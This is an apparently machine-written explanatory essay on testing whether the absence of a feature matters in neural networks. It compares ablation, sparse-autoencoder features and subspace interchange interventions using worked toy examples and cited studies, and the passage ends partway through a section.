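# Testing whether an absent feature matters in a neural network by swapping learned subspaces

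## Background: networks, bases and causes that consist in an absence

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for and which of them the output depends on. They usually look for something present in the input, like a word, a shape or a topic. But an output can also depend on what is missing. A network that sorts restaurant reviews ought to label "the food was good" as favourable, partly because the sentence contains no "not". If the review said "the food was not good", the label should change to unfavourable.

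*What is Missing?* (2026), a paper on explaining individual neurons, uses the term "encoded absence" for cases in which the presence of a concept inhibits a neuron and its absence lets the neuron become active. These cases are easy to overlook because researchers often study a neuron by searching for the inputs that activate it most, and here those inputs contain as little as possible of the inhibiting concept.

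Testing whether an absence matters inside a network is also difficult because someone has to decide which numbers count as the missing feature being "off", and the answer depends on how one describes the numbers.

### Activation vectors and the axes used to read them

For each input, a layer of a network produces a list of numbers, its activation vector. Each number is the activation of one neuron. If the layer has two neurons, the vector is a point in a plane with one axis for each neuron. Layers in working networks often have thousands of neurons, and so thousands of axes, but the geometry is the same.

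Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network computes a logical "and". It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 1 or 0, and should output "true" only when both are 1. Read 1 as "this feature is present" and 0 as "this feature is absent". The two neurons compute

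h₁ = 0.94 x₁ − 0.34 x₂

h₂ = 0.34 x₁ + 0.94 x₂

where 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. The network then adds the two activations, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is above zero. It gets all four possible inputs right.

For the input (0, 1), in which the first feature is absent, the activation vector is (−0.34, 0.94). Neither entry is zero, so a researcher who checked each neuron in the layer would not find one that was off.

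The same vector has different coordinates on other axes. Turning both neuron axes by 20 degrees points them along the directions (0.94, 0.34) and (−0.34, 0.94), each of length one. Multiplying the vector by one of these directions entry by entry and adding the products gives the vector's coordinate on that axis, which is how far it extends along the axis. The part of the vector that lies along the axis is its projection. On the first tilted axis the sum is (−0.34 × 0.94) + (0.94 × 0.34) = 0, and on the second it is 1. The tilted coordinates are therefore (0, 1), the same as the input.

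| Input | On the neuron axes | On the tilted axes | Sum minus 1.8 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | −1.80 | false |
| (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | (0, 1) | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 0) | (0.94, 0.34) | (1, 0) | −0.52 | false |
| (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | (1, 1) | 0.08 | true |

A basis is a set of directions used as axes, and switching from one set to another is a change of basis. This change is a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles and can be undone exactly, so both descriptions hold the same information. But on the input (0, 1), "the first feature is off" corresponds to a zero only in the tilted description. Conversely, the vector (1, 0) has a zero for the second neuron but none in its tilted coordinates, 0.94 and −0.34. Only the zero vector has only zero coordinates in every basis.

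A subspace is the set of all vectors that one can build from one or more chosen directions. In the example, the first tilted axis is a one-dimensional subspace, and the second tilted axis, at right angles to it, is its complement. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, a subspace built from 50 directions has a complement of 950 dimensions.

Parts of some networks do, to some extent, come with a correct set of axes. The toy network only multiplies and adds, but most networks also apply a rule to each neuron separately, such as replacing every negative activation with zero. That rule turns (−0.34, 0.94) into (0, 0.94), but it would change nothing if applied to the same activations written in the tilted coordinates, (0, 1). Because the rule acts on the neuron axes specifically, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) describes the neuron basis as privileged by construction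 in MLP layers, the blocks of a language model where such a rule operates. Language models also have a residual stream, a running vector that components add their results to and later components read from. No neuron-by-neuron rule acts on it. Even so, the paper reports that similar patterns recur along single coordinates of the residual stream in independently trained models, though the effect is subtler than in vision networks.

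However, a privileged axis need not have a single meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats neurons as coordinates supplied by the architecture and features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses. A feature may be spread over many neurons, and a neuron may take part in several features. This is why many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn a long list of directions, called dictionary features, and approximately rebuild each activation vector from a few of them. In this description, a feature is off when its strength is zero, which need not coincide with a neuron being inactive or a coordinate on a rotated axis being zero.

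The case for abandoning neurons is weaker than it once looked. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and that a circuit of roughly a hundred neurons was enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement. Neurons are therefore a reasonable choice of axes for some purposes, though not the only possible one.

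### Causal models and interventions

Whether an absence matters to an output is a question about causes, and researchers on networks mostly borrow their notion of cause from work on causal models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains these with a gas grill. The model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values. The gas knob can stand at 0, 1, 2 or 3; the igniter has the value 1 if someone presses it and 0 if nobody does. Mechanisms, here written as equations, fix the values of the variables that depend on others:

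Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob

Flame = Gas level × Igniter

Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. An intervention sets one variable to a value by overriding its equation and leaves all the other equations unchanged. If we set the flame to 1, regardless of the gas and the igniter, the meat comes out rare. The gas level stays at 3 because the intervention affects only variables that depend on the flame.

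On the interventionist account of causation, X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y in the circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls the required intervention "surgical", meaning that any change it makes to Y must come about only through X. For example, giving patients a useless drug is not a surgical intervention if it speeds their recovery through a placebo effect, because the act of giving the drug, rather than the drug itself, causes the improvement.

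Intervening also tests whether one variable affects another, rather than only whether they vary together. Barometer readings and storms are correlated because air pressure drives both, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. Similarly, an activation may vary with a feature without being used by later layers, and a researcher can only find this out by changing the activation.

A neural network already is a causal model. Its variables are the inputs, neurons and outputs, their values are numbers, and its mechanisms are the arithmetic that the trained weights specify. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, note that researchers can measure and manipulate these variables with perfect precision, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. In the toy network, for example, setting h₁ to 1.34 on the input (0, 1) lifts the final sum from −1.2 to 0.48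 and flips the output to "true". By the interventionist criterion h₁ is a cause of the output. (None of the four inputs ever gives h₁ the value 1.34, though, so this experiment reveals little about what the neuron does in ordinary operation.)

### A plant that nobody watered

Anna goes on holiday, does not water her plant, and the plant dies. It is natural to say that her failure to water it caused its death, and that the holiday caused the failure. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses this case to show why absences are awkward for any theory that treats causes and effects as events. A failure to water does not look like an event, because it is something that did not occur.

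Causal models get around this awkwardness by relating the values of variables, and a value can stand for an event's not occurring just as well as for its occurring. Anna's case needs three variables:

- Away, with the values "yes" and "no";
- Watered, which is "no" if Away is "yes", and "yes" otherwise;
- Plant, which is "alive" if Watered is "yes", and "dead" otherwise.

In the actual case, Away was "yes", Watered was "no" and Plant was "dead". If we intervene to set Watered to "yes", overriding the equation that ties it to the holiday, Plant becomes "alive". Because this intervention changes Plant, the fact that Watered was "no" counts as a cause of the death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulability reaches the same conclusion about a negligent gardener. According to the encyclopedia's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), David Lewis's 1973 theory treats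 a cause as something that makes a difference, and he later amended it to include absences because of such cases. Some philosophers still deny that absences are ever real causes, but the equations above work the same way whichever side is right.

In this model, the equation for Plant treats "no" as a value just like "yes", and the equation for the grill's flame treats an unpressed igniter the same way. We can build a similar small model of the restaurant review, in which the label depends on a variable called Negation, with the values "true" and "false". For "the food was good", Negation has its absent value, "false". To test whether that absence matters, we set Negation to "true", leave everything else in the sentence alone, and see whether the label changes.

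In the plant example, the change to make is clearly to water the plant. But the network has only neurons, not a variable called Negation, so someone must identify which part of the neurons' joint activity plays the role that Negation plays in the small model.

### Matching a small model to a large network

Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a claim is correct. A high-level model, with a few variables that people can interpret, describes a network if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. An introduction from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, S, and then adds the third. On the input 1, 3, 5, the high-level model gives S the value 4 and outputs 9. On 4, 5, 6, it gives S the value 9. If S is changed from 4 to 9 while the model processes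 1, 3, 5, the output becomes 14. If some part of the network plays the role of S, then replacing that part's activation on 1, 3, 5 with its activation on 4, 5, 6 should make the network output 14 as well. Agreement on one pair of inputs is evidence for the hypothesis, but the full claim requires agreement on every pair.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the general condition as an equation:

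τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

L is the network and H is the high-level model. ω(i) is the counterpart in H of an intervention i on L, and τ translates the network's numbers into the model's values. For every intervention i that has a counterpart, applying i to L and translating the result with τ must give the same values as running H under ω(i).

Whether the condition holds depends on which parts of the network one pairs with which variables, as the toy network shows. Its high-level model has a variable V₁ for the first feature, a variable V₂ for the second, and an output that is true when both are true. On the input (0, 1), the first feature is absent and the output is false. Setting V₁ to true makes the output true, so the absence makes a difference in the model.

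We can run the same test in the network by pairing V₁ with the first neuron. On the input (1, 1), where the first feature is present, that neuron's activation is 0.60. If we insert this value and keep the second neuron at 0.94, the final sum is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26. The output stays false, as if the absence had made no difference. On the input (1, 0), where the first feature is also present, the first neuron's activation is 0.94. Inserting that value instead gives a sum of 0.08, and the output becomes true. On the neuron axes, then, whether the absence appears to matter depends on which input supplies the replacement value.

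The problem does not arise when V₁ is paired with the first tilted axis, where both inputs have the value 1. Changing the coordinate from 0 to 1 moves the activation vector to (0.60, 1.28), and the output becomes true in either case, as the model predicts. Geiger and colleagues report that the network matches the model perfectly on these axes. They call the negative result on the neuron axes spurious, since there had been no reason to choose those axes.

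Here the correct angle was known in advance because the network's designers had built it in. In a network that learns its own weights, no designer sets the angle, and a layer with thousands of neurons has infinitely many possible sets of axes. A given absence may appear to matter on some sets and not on others. Can a test show that an absence matters without first choosing the axes?

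## Testing an absence in a fixed basis

In most existing tests, a researcher first picks an axis, such as a neuron or a direction. They then either add the missing concept to the input and measure the activation along that axis, or overwrite the activation and measure the change in output. Both procedures rely on an assumption about what "absent" looks like, in the input or in the activations.

### Adding the missing concept to the input

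In *What is Missing?*, Robin Hesse and colleagues turn the idea of an encoded absence into a definition. Take an input x and a concept, such as a dog's snout. Write z(x, 1) for a neuron's activation when x contains the concept and z(x, 0) for its activation when x lacks it, with everything else in the input unchanged. The neuron encodes the absence of the concept, in the context of x, if

z(x, 1) < z(x, 0)

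A negative weight combined with a positive input can produce such a neuron. Suppose a neuron computes 2 − 3s, where s is 1 if an earlier neuron detects a snout and 0 if it doesn't, and then replaces any negative result with zero. Its activation is 2 without a snout and 0 with one. The positive input here is the constant 2, but it can also come from an average over the previous layer or from a second concept. If it comes from a fur detector, the neuron responds to fur without a snout.

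Flies seem to use a similar arrangement to tell rightward motion from an approaching predator, which produces motion in several directions at once. Hesse and colleagues built a small network by hand based on this arrangement. Its first layer measures rightward and leftward motion, and one of its outputs subtracts the leftward measurement from the rightward one. That output is high for rightward motion only if there is no leftward motion to cancel it.

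They then applied a standard attribution method, which scores each part of an input by how much it raises or lowers an output. On a clip of rightward motion, the method highlighted only the rightward motion, because the clip contained no leftward motion to score. To fix this, they proposed non-target attribution, which computes scores for the same output on inputs from other classes, where the missing concept does occur. On a clip with motion in both directions, this gave the leftward motion a negative score.

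A companion technique, feature visualization through minimization, searches for the input that makes a neuron's activation as low as possible. The search has to use the activation before the network replaces negative values with zero, because afterwards a strongly inhibited neuron looks the same as an idle one.

Networks also learn to encode absences during training. In one experiment, a small network learned to sort images by whether they contained a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" acquired a positive weight from a red-and-blue detector and a negative weight from a green detector. But red pixels also came to inhibit the output for "green pixel", although they carried no information about the class. A neuron can therefore encode an absence that doesn't help with the task.

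For larger image classifiers, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each channel (a set of neurons that apply one filter across the image) and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. Any patch covers something up and adds edges, so they compared the patches that activated the channel least with random ones. In VGG19, the average activation fell from 2.98 to 0.94 with the least activating patches and to 2.68 with random ones. In ResNet-50, it fell from 0.18 to 0.03 with the least activating patches and to 0.16 with random ones, though the difference was smaller in the middle layers. In the final layers, the inhibition was statistically significant in all 512 channels of VGG19 and in 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50. The inhibiting patches often showed a similar class. For example, a channel that mattered for recognising Border collies was less active when the image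 contained parts of a Leonberger.

The result is nearly universal partly because any neuron that some pattern inhibits satisfies the definition, whether or not the network's output depends on that neuron. In a further experiment, pasting in the least activating patches for an image's most important channel changed 84% of ResNet-50's correct predictions, against 8% for random patches. But a pasted patch can also add positive evidence, as a Leonberger's snout does for the class Leonberger. When the researchers prevented any neuron's activation from rising, the figures fell to 8.2% and 3.5%. This smaller gap is the better estimate of how much the predictions depended on absences, though it covers only one channel per image.

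A network can also learn a bias from a feature's absence. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant one did. When they reversed the pairing at test time, the network got 2% of cases right. The usual correction penalises the network for relying on the patch when it predicts "benign". This raised accuracy to 41%, but the network still recognised only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch, apparently because it still used the patch's absence as a sign of malignancy. Penalising the non-target attribution as well raised accuracy to 59% and the share of these malignant lesions recognised to 43%. On images without patches, accuracy reached 81%, the same as for a network trained on unbiased data. The researchers conclude that they removed the bias, but the network still missed more than half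 of the malignant lesions with a patch, which suggests that some of the bias remained.

All these experiments use neurons or channels as the axes. An appendix extends the definition to any unit vector v, whose activation is the coordinate of the activation vector along v. The direction v encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept lowers this coordinate.

This version of the definition, which applies to directions, is too easy to satisfy. Suppose adding a concept moves the activation vector from a to b. The coordinate along v then changes by v · (b − a), which is negative for every direction more than 90 degrees away from b − a. So for any concept that affects the layer, half of all directions encode its absence, and reversing any of them gives a direction that encodes its presence. The sign is less arbitrary on the neuron axes, because an activation function that zeroes negative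 values treats increases and decreases differently. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that with symmetric activation functions, it may be unclear which sign represents the absence. Applying the definition to directions therefore requires an independent reason for choosing a particular v.

### Overwriting a neuron

Ablation changes the activations instead of the input. The researcher overwrites part of an activation vector and observes how the output changes. Zero ablation replaces that part with zero, mean ablation with its average over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation with its value on another input.

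Suppose a network rates restaurant reviews by computing 5 − h stars, where h is the activation of one neuron. h is 4 when the review contains "not" and 1 when it doesn't. Half of the reviews in the reference set contain "not", so the average of h is 2.5.

| Value inserted for h | "The food was not good" (normally 1 star) | "The food was good" (normally 4 stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 stars | 5 stars |
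| Average, 2.5 | 2.5 stars | 2.5 stars |
| Value from "the soup was good", 1 | 4 stars | 4 stars |

For the negative review, all three ablations show that the neuron matters, but the estimated effect ranges from 1.5 to 4 stars. For the positive review, zero ablation suggests that the neuron was lowering the rating, mean ablation suggests that it was raising it, and resample ablation suggests that it had no effect. The average used in mean ablation depends on the reference set. If only one review in ten contained "not", the average would be 1.3, and mean ablation would give both reviews 3.7 stars.

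In this network, the neuron's value is 1 when "not" is absent, and it never takes the value 0 or 2.5. Inserting 1 doesn't test whether the absence of "not" supports the four-star rating, because the neuron is already at 1. The test requires adding the missing feature, whereas ablation is designed to remove one. An interchange intervention adds it by inserting the 4 from a review that contains "not".

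Ablating a direction raises the same problem. It sets the vector's coordinate along that direction to zero, but the coordinate may not be zero when the feature is absent. In the toy network with two inputs, zero was the correct absent value on the tilted axis. On the neuron axes, zeroing the first neuron for the input (0, 1) would change its activation from −0.34 to 0, even though the first feature was already absent.

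Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, gives an example of choosing the wrong coordinates. Attention heads move information between positions in a text. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 144 of them, and each layer mixes its heads' results before adding them to the residual stream. Huang audited existing code that zeroed a head's block of coordinates after the mixing. This was a mistake because every coordinate could by then contain something from every head in the layer, so the code never isolated a single head. On a copying task, the effects of zeroing a head's block before and after the mixing were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

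### How far the verdict depends on the replacement value

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. Huang adds that setting a component to zero can produce activations that never occurred in training, so some of the measured effect may come from later layers receiving unfamiliar input.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into an average part and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. When the researchers compared two groups of heads, mean ablation barely distinguished them, lowering performance from about 60 to about 50 for either group. They used zero ablation instead, as a deliberately aggressive test.

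*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows the difference in a tiny model whose algorithm is known because its weights were compiled from a program. At each position in a text, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It uses one of its connections only for information about each character's position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information and makes the connection appear necessary, while resample ablation replaces it with identical information and makes the connection appear unnecessary. Whether the connection is necessary depends on whether tracking position counts as part of the task.

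An absence that all the reference inputs share would go undetected in the same way. If no review in the set contained "not", the neuron in the star-rating example would always be 1. Mean and resample ablation would both replace that 1 with another 1 and show no effect, even if the ratings depended heavily on the neuron.

For large components, the choice between zero and mean ablation often makes little difference. Li and Subramani ablated sets of attention heads and MLP blocks in five language models on six tasks, and the accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.97. For sets of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they selected the neurons. Their main conclusions held under both methods, but some estimates changed considerably. In two Llama models, one measure of how necessary the selected neurons were fell from 0.48 to 0.39 and from 0.49 to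 0.36 when mean ablation replaced zero ablation.

Other comparisons of ablation methods also found broad agreement. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 40.6 with zero ablation and by 36.3 with mean ablation. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked the components of GPT-2 small by their importance for recalling facts. The same component came first whether the researchers used zeros, averages or values from other inputs as replacements.

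*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests why zero ablation and mean ablation sometimes give such similar results. The correlation between them was at least 0.988 in five model families, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The models with high correlations had average activations very close to zero, while GPT-2's were often well away from zero. In those five families, the two methods inserted nearly the same number, so their similar results are not evidence that the number represents an absence.

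### Dictionary features that are switched off

Dictionary features seem suited to testing an absence because each has a natural "off" state, a strength of zero. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) ablates a feature by subtracting its contribution (its direction multiplied by its strength) from the activation vector and running the later layers on the result.

Subtracting a feature that is already off changes nothing. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found that mean ablation, unlike zero ablation, shifts a score at the text's final position even when the feature is inactive there. But mean ablation inserts the feature at an average strength, which brings back the problem of choosing a value.

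Whether a feature is off also depends on a threshold. The autoencoder first computes a raw score for each feature, and a rule then turns the scores into strengths. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, set out the common rules:

- ReLU, in its standard form, keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero.
- JumpReLU keeps a score u if u ≥ θ, for some threshold θ, and otherwise sets it to zero.
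- TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose the scores for "negation", "food" and "praise" are 0.4, 1.2 and 2.0. ReLU leaves all three features on. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 turns negation off. TopK with k = 1 leaves only praise on. TopK can also turn a feature off when its own score hasn't changed, if another feature's score rises above it.

A strength of zero also doesn't show why a feature is off, because the result after the threshold is the same whether the evidence for the feature faded or something actively suppressed it. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examined the raw scores of features that had dropped out and found that about 80% were near zero and only a few were negative. In most of these cases, the evidence had faded without the active suppression that an encoded absence, in the sense of Hesse and colleagues, requires.

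Whether a feature counts as absent also depends on whether the dictionary allows negative strengths. Zhu and colleagues argue that the common rules split a two-sided concept into two features because they allow only non-negative strengths. Their alternative keeps the scores that are largest in absolute size, and one of the resulting features is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". If that feature has a strength of −1.5, an ordinary dictionary might describe the same activation with "man" at 0 and "woman" at 1.5. Zeroing "man" would then change nothing, whereas zeroing the two-sided feature would remove the information that the word is "woman". *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a variant with a learned threshold on each side, so that a feature is off only when its score lies between the two.

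It isn't clear that two-sided features are better in general. Zhu and colleagues reported more accurate reconstruction with them in four language models, but *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found less accurate reconstruction than with TopK in a language model and a vision model, possibly because of differences in training.

### The same activation in another dictionary

Even with the threshold and sign settled, two dictionaries can differ in which features are off. Let the activation vector for the word "short" be (1, 1), where the first coordinate stands for "starts with S" and the second for everything else about the word. One dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths 1 and 1. Another has (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), with strengths 0 and 1.41. Both reconstruct the vector, up to rounding. But in the second dictionary, the "starts with S" feature is off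 for a word that starts with S, and ablating it has no effect.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this in the language model Gemma-2-2B. One feature was active on most words beginning with S but inactive on "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead. The specific feature pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but it was strong enough to contribute about as much of that direction as the general feature usually did. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed its "starts with S" component, ablating it had no significant effect. They call this feature absorption and found it in all of the several hundred language-model autoencoders they tested. It arises because training rewards autoencoders for using few features, and the second dictionary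 can represent "short" with just one.

A concept can also be encoded in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. On the prompts Li and Subramani used, this unreconstructed part ranged from 6% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's first layer to 53% in a late layer.

Dictionaries trained on the same data from the same model still differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, and two smaller dictionaries for a smaller model shared 42%. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such a dictionary is a useful way to divide activation space, but not a list of the features the model actually uses.

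Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the exercise with 96 TopK autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. ReLU autoencoders had shares of 81% and 0.3%, but rebuilt the activations less accurately. All these figures depend on how similar two directions must be to count as the same feature. With longer training, the share of unstable features levelled off at around 8%.

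The practical damage may be limited, because the unstable features influenced the model's predictions much less than the stable ones did. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from one run lay largely in the same subspace as those from another, although the individual directions differed, so the features were not random noise. They reproduced this pattern in artificial data by placing 20 known features in a two-dimensional subspace. The autoencoders recovered the subspace much more reliably than any of the 20 directions inside it.

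## Swapping a subspace to install or remove an absence

An interchange intervention takes the value that represents "off" from the network itself, whereas ablation requires the researcher to choose it. The researcher runs the network on a source input that lacks the feature, records the contents of one subspace of a layer, and puts them into the same subspace while the network processes the base input.

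In the star-rating example, copying the neuron's value from "the soup was good" into "the food was not good" installs the absence of "not" and raises the rating from 1 star to 4. The researcher doesn't need to know that the neuron's value is 1 when "not" is absent. Copying the value from "the food was not good" into "the food was good" removes the absence and lowers the rating from 4 stars to 1, so the favourable rating depended on the absence of "not".

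That network keeps the feature in a single neuron. If a feature is spread over many neurons, the swap also has to separate it from everything else those neurons encode. Suppose for now that the researcher already has a subspace for the feature. (Distributed alignment search finds one by training.)

### The swap as a formula

Let h_base and h_source be a layer's activation vectors for the two inputs, and let P be the projection onto the subspace, so that P(v) is the part of a vector v that lies in it. The swap replaces h_base with

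h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

The formula subtracts the base vector from the source vector, keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace, and adds it to the base. The result matches the source inside the subspace and the base everywhere else. If the two vectors match inside the subspace, the base stays the same.

We can try this on the small network that computes a logical "and". Its first feature lies along the direction (0.94, 0.34). The base input is (0, 1), which lacks the first feature, and the source input is (1, 0), which has it.

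1. The activation vectors are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.94, 0.34) for the source.
2. Their difference is (1.28, −0.60).
3. The coordinate of this difference along the first feature's direction is 0.94 × 1.28 + 0.34 × (−0.60) = 1, so its projection is (0.94, 0.34).
4. Adding the projection to the base gives (0.60, 1.28).

The network produces this vector for the input (1, 1). The source lacked the second feature, but the swap did not transfer that absence because the second feature lies in the complement.

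Geiger and colleagues define the operation more generally. They use an invertible function R to re-express activation vectors on new axes, and they divide the new space into subspaces Y₀, Y₁, …, Yₖ at right angles to one another:

h_new = R⁻¹( Proj_Y₀(R(h_base)) + Proj_Y₁(R(h_source 1)) + … + Proj_Yₖ(R(h_source k)) )

Y₀ keeps the base's content, and each other subspace receives content from its own source. R⁻¹ converts the result back to neuron activations. The shorter formula applies when R is a rotation and there is one source. In that case Y₀ and Y₁ make up the whole space, so the base's part in Y₀ is R(h_base) minus the base's part in Y₁. Substituting this and undoing the rotation gives h_base + P(h_source − h_base), where P rotates, projects onto Y₁, and rotates back. With several sources, each contributes a term of the same form.

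Geiger and colleagues call this a "soft" intervention because Y₀ still varies with the base input. A subspace swap overrides only part of what the layer computes, whereas setting the grill's flame to 1 meant that the flame no longer depended on the gas at all. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies the same formula to the residual stream to study how language models handle pronouns.

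### Sixteen swaps in the conjunction network

The small network is a good test case because every possible swap can be checked by hand. Its neurons compute h₁ = 0.94 x₁ − 0.34 x₂ and h₂ = 0.34 x₁ + 0.94 x₂, and it outputs "true" if their sum is greater than 1.8. Suppose the first neuron stands for the first feature. A swap then takes h₁ from the source and keeps h₂ from the base, so the new sum is h₁(source) + h₂(base). The high-level model predicts "true" exactly when the source has the first feature and the base has the second.

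Applying the network's equations to all sixteen pairs of inputs gives these sums and outputs:

| Base | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.00, false | −0.34, false | 0.94, false | 0.60, false |
| (0, 1) | 0.94, false | 0.60, false | 1.88, true | 1.54, false (should be true) |
| (1, 0) | 0.34, false | 0.00, false | 1.28, false | 0.94, false |
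| (1, 1) | 1.28, false | 0.94, false | 2.22, true | 1.88, true |

Fifteen of the sixteen outputs match the model. The exception is the swap that failed earlier, with the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), where the sum reaches only 1.54.

The sum falls short because the first feature contributes to both neurons, 0.94 to h₁ and 0.34 to h₂, and swapping only h₁ leaves out the 0.34. The source (1, 0) gives the right output for the same base, but only because two errors cancel. The second feature lowers h₁ by 0.34, and this source lacks that feature, so its h₁ is higher by exactly the amount the swap leaves out. The neuron therefore passes only one of the two removals that should change the output.

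Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees removes both errors. The tilted coordinates equal the inputs, so swapping the first one produces the vector for an input with the source's first feature and the base's second. Because the network handles all four inputs correctly, all sixteen swaps give the correct output.

### Scoring installation and removal separately

Interchange intervention accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues define it, is a single average over all combinations of base and source. The first neuron scores 15 out of 16, or 94%, but its results look worse when the same swaps are sorted by what they do to the first feature. The last column of the table is for a swap that has no effect, such as one in a subspace that the output doesn't depend on.

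| Swaps | Number | Correct, first neuron | Correct, first tilted axis | Correct, swap without effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Installing the absence | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Installing it, where the output should change | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Removing the absence | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Removing it, where the output should change | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Same value in base and source | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

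A swap that has no effect scores 75%, because the model predicts no change for twelve of the sixteen pairs. The problem gets worse with more features. If the output were true only when five features were all present, and each occurred independently in half of the inputs, only one swap in 32 should change the output, so a subspace with no effect would score 97%. To measure whether an absence matters, researchers need a separate score for the swaps that should change the output.

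They also need separate scores for installing and removing an absence. The first neuron gets both decisive installations right but only one of the two decisive removals. A researcher who only installed absences would conclude that the neuron was a perfect stand-in for the feature.

The second neuron, standing for the second feature, also scores 15 out of 16. It fails when the base is (1, 1) and the source is (0, 1). The sum drops to 1.54 and the output becomes false, although both inputs have the second feature and the output should not change. The two neurons have the same pooled score, but the first neuron's one failure occurs when an absence is removed, while the second neuron passes every installation and removal.

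Choosing the pairs differently only partly helps. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define accuracy relative to a distribution of interventions that the researcher picks. In their earlier experiments on whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, they balanced the data so that both output labels were equally common. Balancing the labels in the conjunction network would lower the first neuron's score from 94% to 88% but still not show which direction had failed. *Causal Abstraction* also mentions a stricter measure that takes the largest error instead of the average. One bad swap out of sixteen would be enough to fail it, which makes failures hard to overlook, but few trained networks would pass on a complicated task.

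In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) show that averages hide structured failures in trained networks too. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C" from simple comparisons between words, then tested a subspace meant to hold the final answer, which had an accuracy of about 0.78. They linked two inputs whenever swaps between them succeeded in both directions, and looked for groups in which nearly all inputs were linked. They found two groups, one where "A and B" was always false and one where it was always true. The subspace was a good representation of C alone, rather than a moderately noisy representation of the answer. C is enough to determine the answer when "A and B" is false.

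A high score within such a group can also be misleading. In another experiment, Li and colleagues tested a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that should have held the language spoken in a city. It scored 14.3% overall, but around 98% when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. Swapping "English" for "English" should change nothing, so those successes are weak evidence that the subspace controls the language. Requiring success in both directions is a useful safeguard, but when a pair fails, it doesn't show which direction caused the failure.

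### Why the two directions can disagree

Installing and removing an absence can give different results even when the subspace is exactly right. In the example with tilted axes, the network outputs true only when both features are present. Installing either absence into (1, 1) therefore changes the output from true to false, but removing either absence from (0, 0) leaves it false because the other feature is still absent.

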